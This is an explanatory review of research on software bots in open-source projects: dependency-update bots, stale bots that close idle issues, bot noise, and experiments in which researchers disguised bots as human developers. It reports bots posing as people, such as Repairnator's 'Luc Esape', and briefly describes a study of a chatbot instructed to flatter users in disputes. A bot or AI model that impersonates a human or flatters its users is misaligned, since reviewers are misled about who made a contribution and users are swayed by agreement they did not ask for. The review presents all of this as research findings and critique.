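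In a survey of 62 developers, the main worry was that an update would break something. Mirhosseini and Parnin describe two reactions that recur in later research. One is notification fatigue, where people get so many alerts that they begin to ignore them. The other is upgrade suspicion, where one bad experience makes a developer wary of every later update, however harmless. Only seven respondents used Greenkeeper, so the survey is better evidence of developers' general attitudes than of their views on this bot.

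The low merge rate is compatible with the more frequent updates because a project can reject most of a bot's proposals and still update more often than before, if the bot makes enough of them. A maintainer deciding whether to keep the bot would learn more from how current the software is than from the share of proposals merged.

Greenkeeper also opened an issue when a new release fell within the range of versions that a project accepted automatically and the project's tests then failed. Rombaut and colleagues collected 93,196 of these issues from 9,632 projects. After adoption, they made up about half of the issues in a typical project, or 41.7% in projects with at least the median number of issues. The bot kept commenting on these issues as further versions appeared, and it wrote 96.8% of the comments on them.

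Many of Greenkeeper's alarms were probably false. When tests failed, the bot usually tried restoring the previous version of the library, which should have fixed the problem if the new release had caused it. The tests passed again in only 32% of these attempts. In the rest, the cause was usually something else, such as a misconfigured test system or a fault in the project's own code.

Projects closed 82.3% of the bot's reports, compared with 79.8% of other issues, and popular projects took a median of six days, about as long as for their other issues. But developers commented on only 9.3% of the bot's reports, compared with 74.6% of other issues, and about one in five of their comments called the report a false alarm. Of the reports that stayed open, 99% showed no human activity. Closing reports without comment may be a sensible way to handle routine messages, but it also left no feedback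 about the bot's mistakes.

### Dependabot: high merge rates and frequent adjustments

*Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) found much higher acceptance for Dependabot. The 1,823 active projects in the study had merged 70.13% of the bot's 502,752 routine updates, with half of the merged updates accepted within about four hours. Dependabot may well have been a better bot than Greenkeeper, but the study also included only projects that had merged at least ten Dependabot pull requests. As in the stale bot study, this left out projects that had quickly given up on the bot.

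A merge doesn't always mean that a person approved the change. Other automation merged 8.17% of the pull requests, and one developer reported almost never having to look at them because merging depended on the project's tests.

Developers considered more than the bot's identity when deciding whether to merge Dependabot's pull requests. Some pull requests carried a compatibility score, the percentage of test runs that had passed when projects made the same update. Projects merged about 30% of the pull requests with a score below 80%, and about 80% of those with a perfect score. Only 3.4% of pull requests had a score, and developers may have been responding to their own failing tests rather than the score.

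The projects' Dependabot settings files show signs of fatigue. Of the 1,823 projects, 776 had changed the settings that control how many notifications the bot produces. Of the changes made to the limit on open pull requests more than 90 days after adoption, 62.5% lowered it. In a survey of 131 developers from these projects, 31% agreed that Dependabot often opened more pull requests than they could handle, while 47% disagreed. Opinions probably depended on the project, because one with hundreds of fast-changing dependencies gets far more pull requests than one with five.

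Eventually 206 projects (11.3% of the sample) removed Dependabot. Of these, 141 switched to other automation, mostly Renovate, which offered features such as combining related updates in one pull request. The other 65 (3.6% of the sample) had no identifiable replacement. Erlenhov et al. saw similar switching in their sample, where 77% of projects had used more than one dependency bot. Most developers who gave up on a particular bot seem to have wanted a better one. Noise was the most common theme when developers discussed getting rid of a bot, but that finding rests on only eleven coded passages.

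The merge rates from these studies have different denominators and are not directly comparable.

| Study | Pull requests counted | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| Wyrich and colleagues | All bot pull requests in a sample from across GitHub, including open ones | 37% |
| Mirhosseini and Parnin | Greenkeeper's, in JavaScript projects | About a third |
| He and colleagues | Dependabot's routine updates, in projects that had merged at least ten of its pull requests | 70% |
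| Galaxy study | Dependabot's, in one scientific software community | 69% |

### Why use grew despite the complaints

By 2021, projects had merged more than 6 million Dependabot pull requests, according to Alfadel and colleagues. Dependabot accounts for more than 65% of dependency bot activity on GitHub, according to more recent research cited in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026). Tanaka and colleagues checked 9,165 popular repositories in 2026 and found a Dependabot settings file in 1,529 (17%), though others may have used a different bot or only Dependabot's security updates.

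One likely reason for the growth is that Dependabot helps maintainers keep their projects up to date. He and colleagues measured how far 613 JavaScript projects were behind the newest releases of the software they used. The average lag fell from 74 days three months before adoption to 49 days at adoption and 25 days three months later. The fall before adoption suggests these projects were probably taking updates more seriously anyway, but the researchers' model also found a sudden drop of about 31 days when the bot arrived. In the survey, 91.5% of developers agreed that Dependabot helped keep their project up to date.

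A study of Java software had a similar result. Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, followed 1,677 cases in which a project adopted a release that fixed a known vulnerability. The median delay after the release was 10.4 days in projects with Dependabot's version updates switched on and 110.6 days in projects without Dependabot. Here too, careful maintainers may be more likely to use the bot, and it was switched on in only 8.5% of the cases.

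Dependabot is also free and built into GitHub, which *A Comprehensive Study of Dependabot’s Impact on Vulnerability Mitigation* identifies as its main difference from its competitors. Maintainers can ignore an update with little consequence, at least in the short run, because the bot often replaces it with a newer one. By contrast, a contributor who ignores a stale bot's warning has their issue or pull request closed.

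The people who put up with a dependency bot usually chose it. If it opens too many pull requests, they can make it check monthly instead of daily, exclude certain libraries or replace it. People whose issues a stale bot closes have none of these options. This difference in control could explain why complaints about dependency bots tend to lead to a changed setting, while people annoyed by a stale bot just leave a thumbs-down. If so, maintainers will probably be more patient with an AI coding agent they installed and can adjust than with one that a stranger points at their project, even if both write equally good code. The records are only suggestive evidence for this explanation, because the two kinds of bot also do very different work.

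Maintainers sometimes restrain a bot for reasons other than annoyance. In July 2025, GitHub gave Dependabot a "cooldown" setting, which makes it wait a chosen number of days before proposing a new release. GitHub advertised less noise as one of the benefits. Tanaka and colleagues could establish the motive for 92 adoptions, and 83 of them were about security, because someone may detect a malicious release during the wait. A researcher who saw only the changed setting could easily have attributed it to notification fatigue.

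### Emotional tone before and after bot comments

Vaccargiu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of Bot Participation and Emotional Influence in Open-Source Development*, examined whether people write differently after a bot has joined a discussion. They ran every comment from ten repositories related to the Ethereum blockchain platform through a model that estimates the probability of 27 emotions and a neutral tone. In 1,511 discussions, they compared the human comments before the first bot comment with those after the last bot comment.

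The paper reports a 42.1% increase in gratitude and a 19.2% decrease in confusion in the later comments. These are relative changes in small numbers. The average probability of gratitude rose from about 0.06 to 0.08, and that of confusion fell from about 0.07 to 0.05.

The bots may not have caused either change. People often start a discussion because they have a problem and finish by thanking whoever solved it. Vaccargiu and colleagues acknowledge that tone might evolve naturally, and they had no comparison group of similar discussions without bots. Their significance test doesn't rule this out, because it checks whether the distance between the earlier and later emotional profiles is greater than zero. That distance can never be negative, and any two small sets of comments will differ a little, so the test would probably have given a significant result even if the bots had no effect.

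The result also does not contradict the hostile reactions to the stale bot. The study pooled all types of bot, and only 447 of the 23,937 discussions with a bot response were issues. Nearly all the others were pull requests, where the median first bot response came after 34 minutes, so most of those messages were probably test results and other routine checks. In issues the median was about 60 days, which looks much more like a stale bot. The comparison of tone also included only discussions in which someone wrote after the bot's last comment, so it left out any issue that a stale bot closed and everyone then abandoned.

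Identifying the bots was also difficult. The researchers' automatic screening flagged 337 accounts, but two researchers checked them by hand and found that 243 were not bots.

### Motives and silent departures

An unmerged bot pull request can result from opposite attitudes toward the bot. Some developers told He and colleagues that they used Dependabot only to learn about new versions, then made the updates themselves and let the bot close its pull request. Each of these appears in the data as an unmerged bot contribution, as does a pull request rejected because the maintainer disliked the bot. Written explanations are scarce even for major decisions. Of the 206 projects that removed Dependabot, 27 recorded why. A study of bot pull requests would also have missed the 41.7% of adopted security fixes for which Hasan and colleagues found no linked pull request or issue.

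Silent departures are even harder to interpret. Researchers could check whether a person's account became inactive after a bot closed their work, but they would still not know whether that person had taken offence, lost interest or started a new job.

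## Interviews and surveys on frustration, noise and abandonment

Interviews and surveys reveal some motives that repository records don't show. Developers' main complaint about bots is noise, meaning bot activity that interferes with their communication or work. People who leave a pull request unfinished have usually struggled with the changes a reviewer wants or received no reply. A stale bot can add to the noise and make these contributors' difficulties worse, because it sends another automated message, often to someone waiting for a person to reply.

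Researchers recruited most of their participants through personal contacts, advertisements and emails. People with strong opinions about bots were probably more likely to take part, and people who had left open source because of a bot were probably hard to reach. The number of participants who made a complaint is therefore a poor guide to how common that complaint is.

### How bot activity becomes noise

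Wessel, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Disturb Me*, interviewed 21 people who had worked with bots on pull requests. Eighteen maintained projects that used bots, and three had dealt with bots only as contributors. The researchers looked for participants among people who had posted about GitHub bots and in projects with three or more bots, where complaints about noise are more likely. The team's later bot guidelines probably draw on the same 21 interviews, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

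They sorted the interviewees' complaints into 25 challenges. Some concern building a bot, such as the cost of hosting it, and others concern adopting one, such as fitting its settings to a project. Twelve concern the way bots and people interact. Noise was the most frequent of these, and 12 of the 21 interviewees raised it. Wessel and colleagues then worked out a theory of how noise develops:

1. Something makes the bot behave badly. Its developer may have designed it to comment on everything, or it may have a fault. Some developers have nowhere to test a new version except on live projects.
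2. The bot's behaviour annoys people. Eight interviewees complained about bots that act too often or at the wrong moment, five about long messages, and four about actions that nobody wanted.
3. People experience the activity as noise. This depends on their experience, the project's customs and the number of other bots. One interviewee described a project where 30 bots commented separately.
4. The noise overloads them with information. Notifications pile up, and people have to check whether each one came from a person or a bot.
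5. The overload disrupts conversations and work. Bot messages land in the middle of a discussion, and people miss comments from other humans.
6. People take countermeasures. They change the bot's settings, redesign its messages or stop watching the repository.

Timing alone can turn a harmless message into noise. One interviewee gave the example of a bot that welcomes contributors. If it comments within a second or two, the contributor is still looking at the page and gets no notification. If it comments three minutes later, the contributor gets a notification, assumes somebody has a question, and goes back to find an automated greeting.

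The stale bot can create noise even when it works as intended. When a project first installs it, the bot comments on every pull request that has already been idle for too long, and each comment notifies everyone watching the repository. After an outage, it posts all the comments it missed and closes everything overdue at once.

Maintainers control most of the countermeasures against bot noise. A contributor can do little except turn off notifications, and may then miss the reviewer's reply they have been waiting for.

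Ten of the interviewees gave feedback on the finished theory and agreed that it was accurate, though they suggested small changes. The theory is a plausible account of how noise builds up, but it can't show how much work is lost to noise because nobody counted the notifications or the missed comments.

Paid developers have similar complaints. *An Empirical Study of Bots in Software Development* (Erlenhov, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and Leitner, 2020) draws on interviews with 21 developers, 16 of them at large companies, and a survey of 111 people, 60 of whom had used bots. Interruptions bothered every type of bot user the study identified. The cause was often the combined output of several bots, each of which might have been tolerable alone. In one team, a bot created entries for upcoming tasks and a second bot quickly closed them for inactivity.

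### Newcomers and automated rejection

Three of Wessel and colleagues' interviewees said that bots can intimidate newcomers, who may not expect to meet one or know how to respond. One interviewee thought that long, detailed comments mainly helped novices, while another worried that newcomers would find even one or two of them noisy. The interviewees had about 12 years of experience in software development on average, so these are mostly guesses about how newcomers feel rather than direct evidence from them.

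In *Autonomy Is An Acquired Taste*, Ghorbani, Cassee and colleagues (2023) asked 12 members of four open source communities how they would feel if a bot immediately rejected their pull request. One said that newcomers would find this much worse than established contributors, and described the reaction to having a first contribution rejected this way as "I'm done with this project". Another said they would mind mainly if the bot gave no reason. Two said that even an acceptance would be less enjoyable from a bot than from a person.

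People don't always do what they predict, and seven of the 12 interviewees came from one community, FOSSASIA. But their answers fit the Wikipedia evidence, in which newcomers were less likely to stay when the person rejecting their edit had used a semi-automated tool. The answers also suggest that an auto-closer should at least explain what was wrong. The explanation has to be usable too, as some of Wessel and colleagues' interviewees complained about bots that report a failure without indicating what to do next.

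### Uninvited corrections and bots posing as people

A bot called Orthographic Pedant searched popular repositories for common typos and sent pull requests to correct them. Its description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Orthographic Pedant*, calls it "a repository that tries to feel superior by correcting your mistakes" and invites people to send scathing complaints.

People objected even to a bot that fixed typos, which is about as harmless as a contribution can be. A bot builder interviewed by Wessel and colleagues said the biggest complaint was that developers had never allowed the bot into their projects. People want a choice about whether someone corrects them. The interview gives one person's account of other people's complaints, so it doesn't show how most recipients felt. It does support the earlier suggestion that maintainers are less patient with a bot that a stranger runs on their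 project, however good its changes are.

Invited bots can cause similar resentment. Five interviewees described bots as intrusive. One example was a bot that changes a contributor's work by splitting a long line of code.

Four interviewees also raised the problem of bots that impersonate human developers. Wessel and colleagues note that Wikipedia forbids this, but GitHub did not explicitly prohibit it when they wrote. Developers may be tempted to conceal a bot if they expect people to judge its work more harshly than a human's. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether people do.

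### How much autonomy developers want

After their interviews, Ghorbani and colleagues surveyed 56 people using invented pull request discussions. Each respondent compared four pairs of nearly identical discussions side by side and chose the one they preferred in each pair. Two pairs differed in whether the bot proposed a bug fix on its own initiative or waited for a developer to request one. The other two differed in whether the bot's wording was friendly or purely factual.

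| What the bot did | Preferred | No preference | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed a bug fix, in factual wording | Waits for a request: 31 | 6 | Acts by itself: 19 |
| Proposed a bug fix, in friendly wording | Waits for a request: 31 | 10 | Acts by itself: 15 |
| Asked a newcomer to sign a legal agreement | Friendly: 39 | 4 | Factual: 13 |
| Explained the project's rules | Friendly: 28 | 5 | Factual: 23 |

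Most respondents wanted the bot to wait, but people who used GitHub more than once a month were evenly split. The difference between them and less frequent users was statistically significant (p = 0.015). Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that more experienced developers tend to prefer more autonomous bots, but the even split shows only that frequent users were less opposed to autonomy.

"Experience" here also means how often somebody uses GitHub. Experience with bots made no significant difference (p = 0.27), but only ten respondents could name a bot they had encountered, so the survey could easily have missed an effect. The researchers also did not follow anyone over time, so they cannot tell whether developers come to like autonomy as they gain experience, as the paper's title suggests, or whether people who are comfortable with automation use GitHub more.

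The sample poorly represents the people who run open source projects. Thirty respondents were undergraduates at one Canadian university, and the other 26 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In both scenarios about autonomy, the bot's fix was eventually rejected, which may have made acting without a request look worse, though no respondent mentioned the rejection when explaining their choice. The survey varied who started the interaction but not whether the project had invited the bot. Someone who wants an installed bot to act without prompting may still object to a stranger's bot doing so.

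Most of the people Erlenhov and colleagues interviewed trusted bots with simple, well-defined jobs such as restarting a server, but were warier of bots that change code or need to understand the wider system. Several said they would let bots do more if there were thorough automated tests, very few false alarms, or a limit on how risky an action the bot could take without asking. One said their team could tolerate a bot that missed some problems, because people could fix those by hand, but not one that proposed wrong solutions.

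The same interviewee had also seen the opposite problem, too much trust in bots. Their team used bots to propose changes so that people would consider each result before applying it, but in practice people often assumed that the bot was right and moved on. A high merge rate for a reliable bot may therefore partly reflect reviewers who have stopped checking.

General questions about "bots" are hard to interpret because people have different tools in mind. Erlenhov and colleagues found that, of the 60 survey respondents with experience of bots, 48% mainly thought of a program they could chat with, 19% of one that acts by itself and 13% of one that is unusually clever. The rest fitted none of these types. In another survey, *The Perceptions of Software Engineers Concerning the Utilization of Bots* (2024), nearly half of 37 participants agreed that bots increase productivity. That answer could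 cover both a chatbot that reports test results and a stale bot that closes issues, so it doesn't much help a maintainer choose between them.

### Why contributors leave pull requests unfinished

In the abandonment studies, "abandoned" describes an unfinished pull request, not a contributor who has left the project.

*On Wasted Contributions* (Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues, 2021) examined 265,325 pull requests that outside contributors had sent to ten large projects, including Kubernetes and the programming language Rust. The researchers classified 4,450 of these, or 1.7%, as abandoned. A pull request counted as abandoned if it was unmerged, its contributor had not updated it in the six months before data collection, and its discussion contained a term such as "abandon", "stale" or "no response". The researchers checked 100 of the 4,450 by hand and found seven misclassified, all of which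 maintainers had rejected.

The researchers then read a random sample of 354 pull requests to work out why each contributor had stopped. Most contributors gave no explanation, so the researchers inferred the most likely reasons from the discussion. At least two people classified each pull request. Some pull requests had more than one reason, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Where the obstacle arose | Likely reason | Share of the 354 |
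|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Difficulty addressing maintainers' comments | 45.8% |
| Contributor | Difficulty fixing failed automated checks | 20.9% |
| Contributor | Difficulty resolving merge problems | 14.1% |
| Contributor | Difficulty meeting other project requirements | 1.4% |
| Maintainers | No timely review | 22.6% |
| Maintainers | No timely answer to a question | 9.3% |
| Maintainers | Approved but not merged | 6.5% |
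| Maintainers | Could not agree among themselves | 4.5% |
| Neither | Somebody had already done the work | 3.1% |
| Neither | Depended on other changes | 1.4% |

Obstacles on the contributor's side were the most common, but maintainers were partly responsible for some of them. Merge problems typically arise when a pull request waits so long that other people change the same code. The contributor then has to adapt the work to the new version, possibly several times. One contributor was willing to keep doing this, "but not without some indication that it will eventually be merged". The table lists this as a contributor's difficulty, although a prompt review would often have prevented it. Similarly, a contributor who has time to make changes in March may have none by the time a reviewer requests them in June.

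The search terms may blur the boundary further because they include "stale", a word in the standard warning of the original stale bot. A bot's comment could therefore place a contributor who was still waiting for a reviewer among those who had "abandoned" their work.

Khatoonabadi and colleagues also trained a statistical model for each project to predict which pull requests contributors would abandon. The number of responses from other people was by far the most useful predictor, and in most projects the risk rose after more than three responses. In almost every project, the risk was highest for contributors with no earlier pull requests there. The maintainers who commented on these findings thought that long discussions often indicate disagreement or a hard problem. Some of the extra responses may also have been reminders to contributors who had already left, which would make them a result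 of abandonment and not a cause.

The delay before the first response was one of the weakest predictors, even though the lack of a timely review was the second most common reason in the sample. These results are compatible because a reviewer can reply on the first day, ask for changes, and then stop responding after the contributor has made them. Measuring only the first delay would miss the later wait that made the contributor give up.

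Unresponsive maintainers featured more prominently in *Are You Still Working on This?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2022). According to the summary by Khatoonabadi and colleagues, Li's team read 321 abandoned pull requests from five projects and then surveyed 710 developers from 100 popular projects. The reasons for abandonment involved maintainers' lack of responsiveness and contributors' lack of time and interest. Each method is likely to miss something. A researcher reading a discussion can see that a contributor never made a requested change, but not the reason, such as a new baby. Survey respondents know their reasons, but may find it easier to blame a slow reviewer than to admit that the requested change was too hard.

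### The argument over stale bots

The dispute over stale bots is easier to judge one premise at a time. Some premises are about facts, such as whether idle items are still useful, and others are about what maintainers and contributors owe each other.

Critics of stale bots argue that an inactive item may still be worth keeping. In *GitHub stale bot considered harmful* (2021), the developer Drew DeVault, who disclosed that he worked for a GitHub competitor, describes an issue as a place where users can work on a problem together. Over months or years they add details and temporary fixes, until someone has enough information to write a solution. On this view, sixty days without activity are no reason to close an issue, because the bug is still there.

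This is convincing for bug reports but less so for pull requests, which become harder to merge as the rest of the code changes, and DeVault writes only about issues. Still, a contributor hasn't necessarily given up on an idle pull request. *List of PRs wrongly close by stale bot* (2019), a complaint to the Linux distribution Alpine, listed 13 pull requests that a bot had closed even though, according to the complaint, the submitters had done their part and were waiting for the developers.

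A list like that shows only that such closures happen. In *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?*, Rahman, Akter and colleagues (2026) give a better idea of how often pull requests stall because of the author or the maintainers. They collected 14,234 pull requests that a stale bot had marked in 19 of the 20 projects from the before-and-after study described earlier, and read the general discussion of 1,500 of them to see who needed to act next. The reviewer or another maintainer needed to act in 32.9% of cases, the author in 20.3%, and both in 35.1%. In comments attached to particular lines of code, authors and reviewers were about equally responsible, and technical problems such as failing tests accounted for another 22.5%, but the bot's timer treats all these kinds of inactivity the same way.

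Critics also assume that closing an issue deprives people of something useful. DeVault argues that it denies users a source of mutual help and cuts off a way for new contributors to join. "Denies" is too strong, since people can still find and read a closed issue. But GitHub's issue list shows only open issues by default, so someone with the same bug may miss the earlier discussion and have to diagnose the problem again. The original reporter also has to keep confirming that the bug still exists, or the report will drop off that list. No study here measured how many closed issues described bugs that were still present, so the size of this loss is unknown.

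DeVault also holds that leaving an issue open puts no burden on a maintainer, because nobody is obliged to answer it. Probot's developers, who defend stale bots, think that leaving a contribution open while ignoring it sets false expectations. They have the better case on pull requests, because a contributor who believes a review is coming may spend hours keeping the code up to date, whereas someone who has reported a bug can usually leave it alone.

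That supports the defenders' central claim that an honest closure is better than silence. Khatoonabadi and colleagues emailed 250 leading maintainers of the ten projects in their abandonment study, and 16 replied. One said contributors need a clear signal about whether the project is interested and what they would have to fix. But the same maintainer thought "closer-bots" could not solve this problem and might make it worse.

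The maintainer's objection is strong because a stale bot's closure usually isn't a decision about the contribution. The contributor still doesn't know whether the idea was bad, the code needed work or the reviewer was on holiday. In the discussions that Rahman and colleagues read, an explicit rejection was the reason for the delay in only 0.13% of cases, while 17.8% had little or no exchange between author and reviewer. Maintainers usually close what they reject, so one would expect few rejections among idle pull requests. A short note from a maintainer, such as "we don't have time to review this", would be more honest than a message about inactivity and would take less than a minute to write.

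The other main argument for stale bots is that they protect volunteers' time. Some maintainers are short of time. One in the survey said that their team was overwhelmed and "essentially gave up" on most outside contributions, because the value rarely justified the effort. The same person had once tried to help by finishing outsiders' pull requests, but was soon asked from all sides to do more. However, two others said they made no special effort to rescue stalled work because their projects didn't depend on outside contributions.

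It is less certain whether the bot saves much of that time. It spares maintainers from finding and closing old items by hand, and the before-and-after study found quicker first reviews for pull requests that were eventually merged. But its warnings and the replies from contributors trying to keep their work open also generate notifications. None of these studies measured how many hours maintainers gained or lost.

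Of 7,042 people in Rahman and colleagues' data who had a pull request marked stale, 39.6% later submitted another one to the same project. The share ranged from 21% at the communications software gRPC to 79% at Wikia's main application. The low average could be a sign of discouragement, which would be compatible with the earlier finding that growth in active contributors slowed after adoption. It could also reflect the many people who contribute to a project once, to fix something that affects them, and never intend to return. Rahman and colleagues did not report a return rate for similar contributors whose pull requests had never gone stale, so the figure doesn't measure how many people the delay or the bot drove away.

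The defenders' arguments are strongest when a contributor has ignored a clear request for changes, and weakest when the contributor has done everything and is waiting for a review. One maintainer in the survey described a bot that partly accounts for this. It contacts the people responsible for the code after a week, and only a couple of weeks later warns the submitter that it will soon close the pull request. The first reminder therefore goes to someone who can review the code, though it doesn't guarantee that they will.

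## Field experiments with disclosed and concealed bots

An experiment on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, suggests that people judge a bot's work more harshly than a human's. Two research teams later cited the experiment as a reason for giving their own bots human identities. Neither team properly compared its disguised bot with a disclosed one, so their results show how developers received the bots but not whether the disguise helped.

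### One bot, first as a human and then as a machine

In *Among the Machines*, Murgia, Janssens and colleagues (2016) built a bot that answered Stack Overflow questions about Git error messages. The bot posed as an ordinary user in the first run and revealed that it was a machine in the second. Users rated the answers more positively when they seemed to come from a human, and the difference was statistically significant, according to the summary in *Perception and Acceptance of an Autonomous Refactoring Bot* by Wyrich, Hebig and colleagues (2020).

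Running the two versions one after the other weakens the comparison, because anything else that changed between the runs could also have changed the ratings. For example, if a new version of Git had introduced a confusing error message after the first run, the bot would have given worse answers in the second run and received lower ratings, however it was labelled. Regular users might also have started to recognise its style. If the researchers had chosen the label at random for each question over the same weeks, such changes would have affected both versions about equally.

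The label may also have mattered more on Stack Overflow than it would elsewhere. Wyrich and colleagues point out that users there could assume they were dealing only with other people, so they would not have expected an openly automated answer. Bots are much more familiar in software projects. Some of the penalty may also arise before anyone reads the answer. In an earlier experiment by Spence and co-authors, summarised by Wyrich and colleagues, participants who expected to talk to a robot felt more uncertain about the conversation than those who expected a human, and thought they would like their partner less.

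People who think less of a source don't always treat its output differently. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people who had been in a dispute with someone discussed it with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take their side. Some saw no label, some saw a notice that the chatbot was AI, and others saw warnings about its flattery. The warnings changed how participants saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Code review is very different from a personal dispute, but if reviewers behave similarly, their stated opinions of AI contributors will be a poor predictor of what they merge.

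### Repairnator and Luc Esape

Repairnator is a program repair bot, meaning that it tries to write bug fixes by itself. It came before today's AI coding agents and relied on older repair software. It worked in five steps:

1. Watch public projects for changes that failed their automated tests.
2. Reproduce the failure on the research team's own computers.
3. Run several repair programs to search for an edit that makes the tests pass.
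4. Pass any such edit, called a patch, to a member of the team for a quick check.
5. If the patch looks reasonable, have the team member submit it as a pull request.

In its first year, Repairnator examined 11,523 test failures in 1,609 projects and found patches for 15 bugs, according to *How to Design a Program Repair Bot?* (Urli, Yu and colleagues, 2018). The team submitted none of the patches, because each made the tests pass without properly fixing the bug.

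In 2018, Monperrus, Urli and colleagues submitted a bot's patches under the name Luc Esape. They gave Luc a GitHub account with a profile picture and presented him as a software engineer in their laboratory. They explain in *Human-competitive Patches in Automatic Program Repair with Repairnator* (2018) that they wanted to show that a bot could compete with human programmers. A patch counted as a success only if it was ready before a human had fixed the bug and the project's developers accepted it. The team feared that developers would set a higher standard for a patch if they knew a bot had written it, and so might reject a good one.

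They based this fear on the Stack Overflow experiment, but they overstate its result when they cite it as showing that people accept "strictly identical" contributions less readily from bots. Murgia and colleagues used the same program in both runs, but it presumably answered different questions in each, so the answers were not identical.

The first success took less than two hours. On 12 January 2018, the GeoWebCache project started a test run at 12:28 pm, and it failed two minutes later. Repairnator detected the failure at 1:08 and had a patch by 1:18. A team member submitted it at 1:35, and at 2:10 a developer merged it and thanked Luc. Developers had merged five of the bot's patches by the end of June. Monperrus and colleagues list only the merged patches, so their report gives no merge rate.

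The researchers later disclosed Luc's real identity on each of his pull requests, "for sake of ethics". Monperrus told the interviewer Peter Ardell in November 2018 that some engineers were very impressed and others thought the contributions very basic. These reactions, reported by the bot's creator, concern the quality of the work and don't show whether the developers who had reviewed Luc's patches minded the deception. The researchers' university, KTH, wrote in *Intelligent bot Repairnator joins Eclipse* (2019) that the bot "fooled the Github community".

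The disguise let the team test whether a bot's patch could meet the standard that developers apply to people, but it can't show how many patches the same developers would have accepted from an account labelled as a bot. Perhaps they would have merged all five, since each repaired a failure in their own project. Reviewers may also have been more forgiving towards Luc, who looked like an eager junior developer, than they would have been towards an experienced one.

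The team would also have learned little from comparing a handful of patches. If they had submitted six as Luc and six as a declared bot, developers might have merged four of Luc's and one of the bot's, which would look like a large penalty for disclosure. But if the label made no difference and five of the twelve patches were always going to be merged, a gap at least that large in one direction or the other would appear by chance about 24% of the time.

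Repairnator didn't work entirely alone either, since a person screened every patch before a developer saw it. In November 2020, a successor called R-Hero submitted its first pull request without human involvement, according to *A Software-Repair Robot based on Continual Learning* (2020). The developer declined to merge the patch because it didn't fully fix the bug. A merge rate would count that pull request as a failure, even though the developer said it had exposed a design mistake in the failing test.

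One of Luc's five successes raised a legal problem. A developer at Eclipse Ditto replied that the project could accept work only from people who had signed its contributor agreement, which covers the rights to what they submit. Monperrus and colleagues were "puzzled", because a bot can't sign an agreement and it was unclear whether its operator, its programmers or the designers of the repair method owned the patch. The developer eventually thanked Luc for "going through the Eclipse process" and the project merged the fix. A false identity can therefore mislead a project about who is legally responsible for a contribution, even if the code is sound.

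### An unsolicited recommendation to 52 projects

Another bot gained little from using a human-looking account. In *Sorry to Bother You*, Brown and Parnin built tool-recommender-bot to persuade Java projects to adopt Error Prone, a free program that finds common coding mistakes. Each pull request described the program, gave a generic example of an error it could catch, and changed the project's settings to run it automatically. They deliberately made the bot behave like a telemarketer reading from a script, unable to answer questions or adapt its message to the project.

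Brown and Parnin began with an account openly named after the bot, but it was flagged within a few hours. They then switched to an account that looked human, citing Murgia and colleagues for the view that bots are more effective when they imitate people. They conclude from the flag that bot accounts are ineffective. However, a new account that sends similar unsolicited pull requests to many projects looks like spam, so the flag may have had little to do with what maintainers think of bots.

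Of the 52 projects, two merged the pull request, ten closed it, and 40 did not respond during the study. One of the two that merged it later reversed the change because it had caused problems. The study lasted only about a week, which is a short time for a volunteer project, so some of the 40 may have just been slow to respond.

The 18 comments from developers explain much of the failure. Eight mentioned that the change made the project's automated build fail, usually because Error Prone found mistakes in the existing code and treated them as fatal errors. Five complained that the bot had disrupted the formatting of the settings file. One developer asked for a report on the project's own code instead of a generic example. These complaints concern the change itself and would be equally fair if a person had submitted it.

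Brown and Parnin took their sample from a list of projects compiled for Repairnator, so the two disguised bots dealt with broadly similar Java software. Without a merge rate for Luc, it isn't possible to say how much better Luc's patches did. But the two bots' contributions were very different, since Luc's patches fixed recent failures and the other bot's changes often broke working software.

In a follow-up survey reported in *Sorry to Bother You Again*, Brown and Parnin (2020) showed 15 developers the same suggested correction in two forms. All 15 preferred the version they could apply directly over an ordinary comment that left them to make the change. The original bot had also offered a change that maintainers could accept with a click, so convenience evidently isn't enough when the change causes new work.

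### A declared bot in a team that had agreed to it

The student trial by Wyrich and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its neglected pull requests, did almost the reverse. The researchers asked a team of 11 software engineering students for permission at the start of a six-month project, then announced about two months later that the bot was joining. It did refactoring, which means tidying code without changing what the program does, for example by deleting an unused variable. Everyone knew it was a bot, though it had a human-sounding name, Samantha Bo, and a profile picture. Two students said they liked both.

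Over 41 days, the bot opened 14 pull requests. The team merged ten, rejected none and left four open. In two of those four, the bot had proposed deleting an unused value that the program should have been using. This accidentally exposed a real bug, and the students kept the pull requests open as a reminder to fix it.

The students said they were no more critical of the bot than of each other, but they reviewed its work differently. They mainly looked for logical errors, because they knew the bot didn't understand what the code was for. Past experience also affected how closely they checked, and one student described checking certain teammates' work more closely because of earlier mistakes. So a label can help reviewers decide what to check, even if it doesn't make them more hostile.

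A lack of willing reviewers limited how many pull requests the bot could open. After 11 days, the researchers capped it at four open pull requests at a time, at the request of the two students who had dealt with it so far. The queue soon filled, and the bot opened only three more pull requests in the remaining 30 days. Most of the students later thought the limit had been a mistake. One argument was that a long list of unreviewed pull requests would at least have pushed someone to clear it.

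The researchers attribute the neglect partly to diffusion of responsibility, where people do less because others could act. Six of the nine students in the final interviews said they relied on a few teammates who already did most of the reviewing. Students also had trouble finding reviewers for their own work. In their later study of GitHub pull requests, Wyrich and colleagues add that making a bot wait had no short-term consequences for the team. Students most often suggested making particular people responsible for the bot's pull requests. A project could do the same for an AI coding agent.

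The trial is weak evidence that disclosure has no downside. The changes were simple, the participants were students, and they were talking to the people who had supplied the bot. The trial also had no concealed version for comparison, so the claim that participants treated the bot like a teammate relies on their self-reports.

Wyrich and colleagues also describe a study in which Marcilio and co-authors generated similar clean-ups automatically but submitted them by hand to projects that had already expressed interest. The table compares this study with the other three.

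| Trial | What it proposed | Openly a bot? | Had the recipients agreed? | Pull requests merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairnator | Fixes for failing tests | Not at first | No | 5 by the end of June 2018 |
| tool-recommender-bot | A new checking tool | No | No | 2 of 52 |
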